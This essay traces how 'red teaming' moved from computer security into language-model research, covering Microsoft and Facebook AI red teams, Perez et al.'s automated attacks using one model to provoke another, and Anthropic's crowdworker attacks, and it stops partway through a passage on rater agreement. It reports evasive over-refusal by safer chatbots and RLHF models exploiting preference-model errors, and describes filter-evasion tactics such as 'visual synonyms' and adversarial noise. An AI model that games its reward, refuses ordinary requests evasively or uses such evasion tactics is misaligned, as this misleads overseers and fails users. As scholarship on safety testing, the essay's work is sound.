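# How "red teaming" entered machine learning research on language models, 2018 to 2022

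## Red teaming in computer security and the first AI red teams, 2018 to 2021

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own plans or systems to find their weaknesses before an opponent does. The name comes from military war games, in which a red side played the enemy. In computer security, a red team is a group of specialists who try to break into their own organisation's systems with the methods a real intruder would use, then report what they got into so that others can repair it. Microsoft, in a 2023 post about its own teams, describes the work as "emulating real-world adversaries and their tools, tactics, and procedures".

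Machine learning researchers adopted the term "red teaming" between 2018 and 2022, and by the end of that period some used it to mean deliberately searching for inputs that make a model produce harmful text (the harmful-output sense). Two papers did most to establish this new usage. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind and New York University, used one language model to write test questions for another. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, paid people to get a chatbot to produce harmful text in conversation. Earlier, company teams had done work much closer to ordinary security testing, and a policy report had recommended red teaming to AI developers in general. The documents show less of a connection between these earlier efforts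 and the 2022 papers than one might expect from the shared term.

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to continue or answer. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually with a probability attached, like a filter that estimates how likely a photograph is to contain nudity. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different outputs and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more frequent. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. The best-known case comes from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and Canton Ferrer reproduces it in *Abuses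 and misuses of AI*, a set of slides about red teaming at Facebook. A classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after the researchers add a faint pattern of noise.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft dates its AI Red Team to 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that the team grew out of the company's existing red teaming groups. It first looked mainly for traditional security vulnerabilities and tried evasion attacks on classical machine learning models, such as the classifiers companies ran before text-generating models became products. An evasion attack feeds an adversarial example to a model already in use, so that, for example, a malicious file passes as harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations between 2021 and October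 2024, and they report that in 2021 the team still worked primarily on application security, which concerns flaws in the software around a model at least as much as flaws in the model itself.

All of this comes from later accounts. The 2023 post also gives the year as 2018. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, goes further and calls it the industry's first red team focused on AI. But in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, named Facebook as the first company to start an AI red team and called the area unexplored for everyone else. Perhaps a small group at Microsoft was already doing the work in 2018 without yet calling itself an AI red team, or perhaps the 2020 sentence was careless. The later accounts agree on the year, but they all come from the company or its staff,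 and the claim to have been first is doubtful.

Microsoft staff's publications from those years are better evidence of how they understood their work. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which revised a 2018 version, lists eleven intentional and six unintentional ways that machine learning systems fail. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to force a wrong result, extract private training data or steal the model. In an unintentional failure, a system gives a formally correct but unsafe result, for instance because nobody tested it under realistic conditions. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of the eleven intentional attacks break no technical rule of access. In one of their examples, researchers recovered a credit-risk model hosted by BigML in ten minutes, with 1,150 queries of the kind any customer could send. Such attacks differ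 from the usual idea of a break-in, and the description fits chatbots fairly well, since a person can provoke a chatbot using only ordinary access.

Neither list includes harmful text as such. The taxonomy does discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and took down after users led it to post racist messages, but it classifies the incident as poisoning, the corruption of the data a system learns from.

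Microsoft used the taxonomy in a threat-modelling guide for its engineers, a procedure for working out who might attack a system and how. It asked everyone building machine learning systems to use the guide before release. Security staff got a "bug bar", a scale for rating how serious a flaw is. Few other organisations were doing anything similar. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for their 2020 paper, and 22 said that they did not secure their machine learning systems. Three others, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction gives 25 instead of 22, which does not match its own findings.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said that such attacks looked "futuristic". The sample was small and included no start-ups, but 22 of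 the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, so if anything it leaned towards organisations with most reason to care about security.

In the same paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues define red teaming as the work of an independent security team that exploits a system "through any means possible" to estimate how likely an attack is, while threat modelling deals with how much damage the attack would do. Their interviews covered only failures caused by a malicious attacker. They also asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the catalogue of hacking techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and several partners released one, the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix. Microsoft also built Counterfit that year, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems.

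Microsoft's early work was almost entirely red teaming in the security sense. Siva Kumar's recollection in SC Media supports this. He writes that when the team got access to GPT-4, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the tools, taxonomy and procedures it had built "did not work", and the team had to rethink what an attack was and who the attacker might be. Microsoft did not adopt a definition broad enough to include harmful content until later.

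### Facebook's AI red team

Facebook's problem was different because so many of its AI systems existed to keep content off its platforms, and users were already evading them. According to The Hustle's July 2020 article *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn*, users in 2019 could get a nude picture past the company's moderation algorithm by laying dots or a grid over the skin, and they switched to other shapes when Facebook caught on. The red team's job was to look for patterns in such failures instead of fixing one trick at a time.

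*From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (2023) dates the team to 2019 and mentions its "risk-a-thons", internal contests in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes (realistic but false videos or pictures made with machine learning) past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. Cristian Canton Ferrer, a research manager on the team, explained the work in slides that cite papers from 2020. He separated abuses of AI from misuses. An abuse forces an AI system to make a calculated mistake. In his first real example, a filter rates one version of an image objectionable with 99% confidence and another version safe with 95% confidence. A misuse uses a working AI system to do harm, such as generating portraits of nonexistent people as profile pictures for fake accounts.

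Both arise in deepfake detection, where the red team's own side runs a classifier and the opponent runs a generator. Canton Ferrer cites an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid in which a detector first rated a synthetic face 87% likely to be fake. The rating fell to 1% after they added noise so faint that the slide magnifies it a thousand times to make it visible. Canton Ferrer's list of things to try in a risk-a-thon on deepfake detectors includes simpler tests too, such as make-up, scarves and hats, and faces with burns or vitiligo, a condition that causes patches of pale skin. He also warned about the metrics, because real videos so outnumber deepfakes that even a detector with a tiny false-alarm rate will flag more real videos than fake ones.

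Canton Ferrer defines risk much as Microsoft does, as severity multiplied by likelihood, but his idea of a red team is looser. He took his definition from Wikipedia, where a red team helps an organisation by opposing its point of view. He traced the practice to the devil's advocate of the sixteenth-century Catholic Church and to the "10th Man Rule" associated with the Yom Kippur War of 1973, under which somebody has to argue against a unanimous opinion. Both roles involve arguing rather than breaking into systems, but the team's daily work was finding ways to defeat systems in production. It left the defences to a separate "blue team".

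Facebook's hate-speech and nudity tests covered similar subject matter to red teaming in the harmful-output sense, but they tested for a different kind of failure. Somebody else takes the picture or writes the insult, and the classifier fails by letting it through. A chatbot that fails in the harmful-output sense has written the insult itself. Testers of a classifier ask how an opponent could disguise a known kind of content, while testers of a chatbot ask what the model might write, and in the second case it is often unclear who the opponent is, or whether there is one.

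### The 2020 policy report and its sequel

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended red team exercises to AI developers in general. Their 59-author report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, covers ways developers could back up their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence that other people can check. It also proposes third-party audits, bounties for outsiders who report problems, and sharing information about incidents.

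"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defines a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by dedicated teams that take on an attacker's mindset and methods. It recommends that organisations developing AI run such exercises on their own systems and share best practices and tools. It argues that developers are bad at foreseeing what will go wrong with what they build, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. It also argues that knowing a laboratory has a red team should raise confidence in the laboratory's claims, but only to the extent that effective methods exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them. It describes those methods as being at an early stage in 2020.

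Most of this is the security sense, and the authors say as much when they point to computer security as the model. In two places they go beyond it. They write that the risks developers miss include "both inadvertent failures and deliberate misuse", and an inadvertent failure needs no attacker. They also add a footnote saying that red teaming could assess various properties of AI systems, and that they concentrate on safety and security because of the expertise of the people who wrote that part. On this reading a red team could perfectly well look for offensive replies from a chatbot. The authors do not propose it, however, and the report deals with harmful bias under a separate heading, as something for audits and bounties to uncover. Language models come up in the red teaming section only in a footnote, which recalls that developers had compared notes in 2019 on the risks of systems that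 understand and generate language. The authors use this as an example of a field narrow enough for red teamers from different companies to form a community. (They liked that idea, though they worried that if everyone tested in the same way the result could be a false sense of security.)

Twelve of the report's authors returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in December 2021. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes red teams as professionals who look at a system "from the perspective of an adversary" to identify exploitable vulnerabilities.

 

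That wording is narrower than the 2020 text because it drops inadvertent failures. Avin and colleagues found AI red teams mostly in large industry and government laboratories. They thought AI red teaming could grow naturally out of the cybersecurity red team community if it acquired new kinds of expertise. They mention language models as something people might misuse for online disinformation, an example in which the danger comes from the person using the model. Two months later, Perez and colleagues published a paper on problems with the model's own replies to ordinary-looking questions.

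### What connects these efforts to the 2022 papers

The Anthropic paper by Ganguli and colleagues has a documented link to the policy work. To explain red teaming, Ganguli and colleagues cite four works: the 2020 report, the *Science* article, the paper by Perez and colleagues, and a 2019 study by Emily Dinan and colleagues in which people attacked a classifier of offensive language so that the researchers could make it more robust. Amanda Askell and Jack Clark co-wrote both the 2020 report and the Anthropic paper. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on the report and the *Science* article, commented on drafts of the Anthropic paper. Ganguli and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account of red teaming its image generator DALL·E 2, which Krueger and Miles Brundage, the 2020 report's first author, helped write.

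The link to the company teams is far weaker. The Anthropic paper cites nothing by Microsoft's or Facebook's AI red team. The closest connection is indirect: Ganguli and colleagues cite the 2020 report, in which Brundage and colleagues cite Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance in a footnote as an example of early efforts. When the Anthropic researchers were unsure how to proceed, they interviewed professionals in Trust & Safety, the branch of technology companies that deals with harmful content and the people who review it. They mainly learned how to protect their testers' well-being. They also write that they worked "in isolation", so the community of red teamers that the policy authors had hoped for was evidently not there to help them.

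Perez and colleagues cite neither the 2020 report nor the *Science* article, and no publication by a company's AI red team. The security research they cite concerns adversarial examples and attacks that extract private training data. Their discussion still uses many security terms, including internal red teams and external adversaries, "blue teaming", and security through obscurity. The paper does not show where they got the term "red teaming". Work they did not cite may still have influenced them, since a term so common in technology companies hardly needs a citation. The methodological predecessors they cite are mostly studies in which people wrote difficult inputs for language systems by hand, including the 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

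Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how separate the two literatures were. Perez and colleagues open their paper with a quotation from the statement Microsoft published after withdrawing Tay in 2016, and Siva Kumar and colleagues had cited the same statement in their 2019 taxonomy. The taxonomy describes Tay as a system whose training data attackers had corrupted, while Perez and colleagues describe it as a chatbot that sent offensive messages to more than 50,000 followers because its makers had not found the inputs that triggered such messages before the public did.

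## Perez et al. 2022: using one language model to test another

Perez and colleagues wanted to automate work that people had been doing by hand. They quote Microsoft's statement about Tay, in which the company admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and describe their aim as reducing the number of such oversights. People can look for oversights by writing provocative messages, but they are slow and expensive, and they try only what occurs to them.

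### Finding failures by hand

Two studies from Facebook AI Research had set the pattern for this manual work. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that they considered offensive but that a classifier of offensive language would label safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process, for three rounds and 3,000 messages in total. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. They produced another 3,000 examples by writing their messages as replies in a conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89. In a conversation, an insult can depend on the previous message. For example, telling someone to follow their dream "to not work in a gas station" is an insult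 only if they have just said that they work in one.

These workers were attacking a filter, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 14 turns, and the human went first. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting BAD dataset holds 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. The annotators judged about 40% of the messages offensive, and the bots had written a third of those. Workers tended to start with swearing, which existing filters caught easily, and they did better once the instructions told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics. Perez and colleagues cite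 the version published in June 2021, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*.

The phrase "red team" does not appear in the main text of the 2019 paper or of the 2020 version of the BAD paper. Both discuss Tay and "adversarial" attacks. Dinan and colleagues took their build-break-fix procedure from work on writing secure programs, so an idea from security reached this research under another name. Perez and colleagues later described the BAD work as "manual red teaming".

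By 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues had used a program to search for inputs that set off offensive text. It relied on gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output. One of the strings it found began "TH PEOPLEMan goddreams", which no ordinary user would type. Perez and colleagues wanted readable questions, because users might actually ask them. They also wanted a method that works without access to the model's internals.

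### The three steps and the four ways of writing questions

In Perez et al.'s procedure, a language model called the red model writes a question x, and the target model, the one being tested, writes a reply y. A harm classifier then computes r(x,y), the probability that the reply is offensive. The researchers count a reply as offensive if r(x,y) is at least 0.5.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To make Gopher act as a chatbot, Perez and colleagues gave it a handwritten introduction that described a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant and included a sample conversation. The red model was also Gopher, with different prompts. For the classifier, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on BAD.

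The simplest way of writing questions, zero-shot generation, prompts the red model with only the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone", which the model then continues. The researchers sampled 500,000 different questions this way, most of them small talk about work, family or hobbies. The chatbot still replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%).

Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of those questions to the list as examples for the red model to imitate. It picks them at random, weighting each question by e^(r/T), where r is the score of the chatbot's reply and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With T = 0.1, the value Perez and colleagues used, a question whose reply scored 0.9 has a weight of e^9, about 8,103, and one whose reply scored 0.1 has a weight of e^1, about 2.7. The first question is therefore e^8, or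 about 2,981, times as likely to be picked.

For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the red model on the questions that had made the target model fail, using 90% of them for training and the rest for validation. They made only one pass through the training examples because more would have narrowed the range of questions the red model generated.

Reinforcement learning starts from that fine-tuned model and gives it a reward of −log(1 − r) for each question, where r is the classifier's score. A score of 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.1 and a score of 0.9 about 2.3, and the reward keeps rising as the score approaches 1. A red model trained on this reward alone can end up repeating one successful question. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by how much the next-word probabilities have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).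 The penalty is weighted by α and the reward by 1 − α, so a smaller α allows more drift.

| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Repetitiveness (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
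| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People (from BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

### Difficulty against diversity

Self-BLEU measures how much of a question's wording recurs in other questions from the same method, so a high score means repetitive questions. In the table, it rises with the success rate. At α = 0.3, the red model got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which the chatbot answers badly, so developers learn a great deal about one weakness from these results. The zero-shot questions draw offensive replies far less often but are much more varied. Perez and colleagues see a use for both, with varied questions for coverage and difficult ones to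 imitate a hostile user.

The trade-off between success rate and diversity is weaker than the table suggests. In an appendix, Perez et al. repeated the zero-shot and few-shot tests with a 7-billion-parameter red model. With the few-shot temperature lowered to 0.001, few-shot questions had a success rate of 13.4%, compared with 4.3% for zero-shot questions, and were almost as diverse (Self-BLEU of 33.7 versus 32.5). However, 36.1% of the few-shot questions were themselves offensive, compared with 4.8% of the zero-shot questions. Offensive questions are less useful for learning how the chatbot treats polite users.

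Questions written by people did about as well as those from the mildest form of reinforcement learning, though more of the human questions were themselves offensive. Perez and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of testing complement each other. They also found that 37 of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that most strongly predicted an offensive verdict never occur in BAD. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the BAD workers were talking to other chatbots, which may have tended to give different offensive replies.

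Perez and colleagues used the analysis to suggest specific fixes, but they do not report trying them. The chatbot's replies included a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, where a developer could delete it. Replies containing "an idiot" were offensive 82.2% of the time, so a developer could block the phrase.

### Leaks, phone numbers, groups and long conversations

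Perez and colleagues also used the same 500,000 questions to test whether the chatbot leaked its training text. They counted a reply as a leak if it shared 13 consecutive words with that text, and they found 1,709 leaks. Some were harmless quotations that the question had asked for. In 821 cases, however, the 13 words occurred only once in the training text, so the model can repeat even rare passages. In one reply, the chatbot presented a blogger's list of favourite books as its own.

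To test for contact details, Perez et al. changed the heading of the list so that the red model would ask for phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training text, including around 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave out a suicide hotline in the wrong context, or a hospital's number as its own. Seventy-two numbers, including real mobile numbers, occurred exactly once in the training text. Requests for home addresses produced a single match, apparently invented, and they conclude that this risk is low. Their conclusion is limited to the questions they asked and the address pattern they searched for, and differently worded questions might have produced more addresses.

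To look for bias between groups, the red model generated both the names of groups and question templates that would fit any group. The chatbot was most often offensive about majority groups such as white men, while its replies about Jainist people and Sufi Muslims were positive. Perez and colleagues suspect that the handwritten introduction caused this, because its instruction to be inclusive may favour groups whose values seem to match. Generating the groups means that nobody has to guess in advance who will be treated badly, though the red model also produced some odd ones, such as "people who like brunch" and gnomes. The comparison depends on the classifier treating all groups alike, and they warn elsewhere that such classifiers are often biased.

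Finally, Perez et al. let the two models talk for up to 16 turns, in 4,000 conversations per method. Whenever the red model tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been. They write that offensive replies "beget" more, and advise ending such conversations early. They may well be right, but some conversations probably started on worse subjects than others, and this alone would produce part of the pattern.

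### How much of the method was automatic

The method can start without handwritten questions, and a program can detect leaks and contact details without human judgment by matching 13 words or the format of a phone number. A classifier also automates the check for offensive replies, but its standard still comes from people, because it was trained on BAD, which English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States labeled. Perez and colleagues also adapted offensive questions from BAD into the example templates for their bias test. In one version of the long conversations, they showed the red model samples from the 85 BAD dialogues in which a bot had given at least seven offensive replies.

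The way crowdworkers had collected the data also biased the classifier. In BAD, the human always speaks first and was trying to cause trouble, so messages in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as those in even-numbered positions. The classifier therefore became more likely to rate any opening message as offensive. After noticing this, Perez and colleagues put "Hello" in front of each red-model question before scoring it, and the number of questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

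On BAD itself the classifier was right 84.5% of the time, so some of the 18,444 failures are probably false alarms. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the classifier's labels for Gopher's replies. The 42.3% for reinforcement learning calls for even more caution, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the success. A red model trained this way may learn to find replies that the classifier wrongly labels offensive. Xu and colleagues had warned of the opposite problem in 2020: a chatbot that filters its replies with a classifier will look perfect if the same classifier then grades it. They recommended human judges for such cases.

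Perez and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. When the classifier is unreliable, they advise having people check the replies it flags. They consider missed failures worse than false alarms because a whole kind of harm can go unnoticed. For example, a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. The red model also writes more about some topics and groups than others, and generating hundreds of thousands of questions only partly makes up for that.

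### Internal testers and outside attackers

Attackers could use a method that finds thousands of failures in a company's chatbot just as well as the company could. Perez and colleagues concede that attackers have some advantages. They need only one success, so the company has to prevent every attack. They may also think of a harm that the company never tested for, and an attack that worked on one model often works on another.

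Perez et al. nevertheless argue that internal testers have an advantage over outside attackers. Companies usually limit how many questions an outside user can send, while their own testers can send as many as their computers can handle. Internal testers can also inspect the model and its training text, which lets them confirm that a leaked number is real. They can use the target model as the red model, as this study did, and ask about things that only that model has memorised. Above all, they can test before release and repair what they find. Perez et al. also count secrecy about the model as an advantage, but they expect it to be limited because attackers can practise on a similar model. The argument depends on the company doing the testing and acting on the results. It also applies much better to a company's own commercial model than to a model whose weights anyone can download, since outsiders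 can use a downloaded model without limits.

### What became of the two weaknesses

Researchers first addressed the repetitive questions. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explained that reinforcement learning gets stuck because, once a few questions earn high rewards, nothing in the training encourages the red model to look for others. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the questions varied but made them much less effective. The team instead gave the red model extra reward for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording or meaning, and got more varied questions with no loss of success.

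Later that year, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), split the task in two. The researchers first had a language model list many different goals for an attacker, then trained a red model to reach each goal while rewarding it for new tactics. They added this reward because questions that scored well on the usual measures of diversity could still rely on a few tactics.

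It is hard to tell how far this has solved the problem, because most researchers do not measure how diverse their attacks are. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, gathered in June 2025. Only 11 measured diversity, and eight of those used Self-BLEU, as Perez and colleagues had done.

Their review is mainly about the other weakness, the judge. Five of the 76 papers had their own definition of harm and 23 had none. Most of the rest used a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judging program counted as harmful. BAD is among the datasets they used for their categories of harm, so later research still relied on the judgments of Facebook's crowdworkers.

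Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 harmful requests each, and gave the same replies to eight judges from the papers: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four prompts for a language model. For Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to one of the researchers, who labelled the replies by hand. The first classifier's figure was low mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews, and the second's was high mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the first classifier and more dangerous under the second, while the human labels showed little difference.

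One person's labels are a weak reference, as the authors acknowledge. But the eight judges agreed when the difference was large, all rating a second, much stronger attack at least 58 percentage points above the first. In the 2022 results, the gap between 3.7% for zero-shot questions and 42.3% for the strongest reinforcement learning might therefore hold under a different classifier, while the mildest reinforcement learning's narrow lead over human questions, 13.9% against 11.7%, might not.

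## Ganguli et al. 2022: paying people to make a chatbot misbehave

Anthropic had people carry out the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues published their study in August 2022, six months after Perez et al., whose first author, Ethan Perez, contributed to the framing of the later study. Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, so the work began before the earlier paper came out.

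Ganguli and colleagues define red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". The 2020 policy report's definition covered only finding flaws, and security red teams normally leave repairs to others. Anthropic wanted to use the same conversations to discover harmful outputs, measure how easily people could provoke them, and reduce them.

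### Two other efforts from spring 2022

Anthropic had already reported on the third aim in April. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots on crowdworkers' comparisons between pairs of replies. Their core dataset held 44,000 comparisons from people who wanted help with a task and 42,000 from people trying to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. They left the details of the attacks to a later paper, Ganguli et al. (2022).

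The same month, OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers in February to "red team" it. They advised OpenAI to release it only to trusted users at first, and the company started with about 400 people. Testers also got past the filters against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content but don't name it. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recount in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

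OpenAI picked its testers for their knowledge of particular fields, while Anthropic hired crowdworkers and didn't know what expertise they had. Both groups of testers found similar problems, including bias, harassment and misinformation. The DALL·E 2 testers also looked at copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli and colleagues did not consider. But OpenAI's 23 experts could not have produced tens of thousands of comparisons for training a model.

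### What the workers did

Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for paid work. In its instructions, Anthropic asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive and harmful things. Anthropic also suggested some topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious swearing and keep to one topic per conversation.

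A worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then opened a conversation with the chatbot. At each turn the chatbot produced two replies, and the conversation continued from the one the worker chose as more harmful. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid task. The researchers assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they were attacking.

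Each turn, the worker saw two replies, which gave them two chances to catch the chatbot misbehaving and produced a record of which reply they found worse. Ganguli and colleagues call "harmful" a complex and subjective concept, and they deliberately left its definition to each worker.

### From choices to a safer chatbot

The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two replies people would find less harmful. It gives each reply a score, with higher scores meaning less harm. Bai and colleagues give the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the replies' scores. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A is one point ahead, and about 88% when A is two points ahead.

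Anthropic used the preference model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot generates 16 replies, the preference model ranks them, and the user sees only the best. The workers saw the best two because they had to choose between them. Rejection sampling doesn't change the chatbot itself, but each turn takes as much computing as generating 16 replies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the chatbot, using the preference model's score for each reply as the reward. Bai and colleagues subtract from this reward 0.001 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift that Perez et al. also used. They suspect that such a small penalty was unnecessary. Perez and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to improve the attacker, whereas Anthropic used it to improve the target.

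Workers attacked chatbots with and without these measures, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Almost half of the 38,961 attacks were on the largest prompted model, because those attacks supplied the training data for the preference models.

| Type of chatbot | How it differs | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation shows it how to chat | 5,152 | Flat |
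| Prompted | 14 sample conversations show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The preference model picks the best of 16 replies from the prompted model | 3,981 | Flat |
| RLHF | Training on the preference model's scores | 7,871 | Rises |

For the last column, the researchers scored each of the chatbot's replies in a conversation and kept the lowest score. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, and at 52 billion parameters they did as well as rejection sampling, which was the hardest to attack overall. Prompting made little difference, which surprised Ganguli and colleagues because they had earlier found that the same prompt made models less toxic. They suggest that the fixed test sentences in the earlier work were easier to handle than a person who keeps trying.

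No measure made the chatbot safe. Many conversations still had very low scores with both rejection sampling and RLHF. In one published example, an RLHF model helped with a harmful request for a while, making up some of the information, before it refused.

### Why the safest models were evasive

Ganguli and colleagues add that the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Bai and colleagues had seen a similar problem with RLHF, where many of their earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on harmlessness, and it is easier for a model to learn than being useful.

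Bai and colleagues traced part of the problem to the attack task. Workers always chose the more harmful reply, so conversations got steadily worse, and after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They advised others who want to train harmless chatbots to have workers choose the better reply. Choosing the worse reply suited the aim of finding failures but got in the way of reducing them. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

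### Does RLHF get safer with size?

The best-known result of the study is that RLHF models get harder to attack as they grow. It appears in the preference model's scores but not in the workers' own ratings, which show no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot. RLHF also trains a model to raise the very score that shows the trend. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that they expected such scores "by design". (The footnote says "low" scores, presumably a slip, since a low score means more harm.)

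A chatbot's score can rise without the chatbot getting better. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They used one model to reward the chatbot and the other only to check it. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the rewarding model gave higher scores than the other, so the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to the rewarding model. This check may miss errors that both models share.

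Rejection sampling has the same circularity, since the preference model chose the replies and then scored them. But the workers also rated those chatbots the hardest to attack, so that finding doesn't depend on the score alone. Human judgments also support the claim that RLHF reduces harm. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies directly, and found that models trained to be both helpful and harmless were much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful. The effect of model size remains in doubt, because the score is the only evidence for it in the 2022 attacks.

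Ganguli and colleagues checked other explanations for their results. Some workers were better attackers than others, some tried more harmful things, and the two marketplaces might have attracted different people. The main results held in a linear mixed-effects model that estimated each worker's skill separately and adjusted for the marketplace and the harmfulness of the planned attack. These controls make the comparison between chatbots fairer, but they cannot remove the circularity.

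The workers' ratings have weaknesses too. Anthropic could build the rejection-sampling and RLHF models only after people had attacked the prompted one, so some workers had probably had more practice by the time they attacked the newer models. That practice could have hidden an improvement in the models' resistance to attack. People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

### How far people agreed about harm

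To measure that disagreement, the researchers had three other people rate each of 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. They report Fleiss's kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

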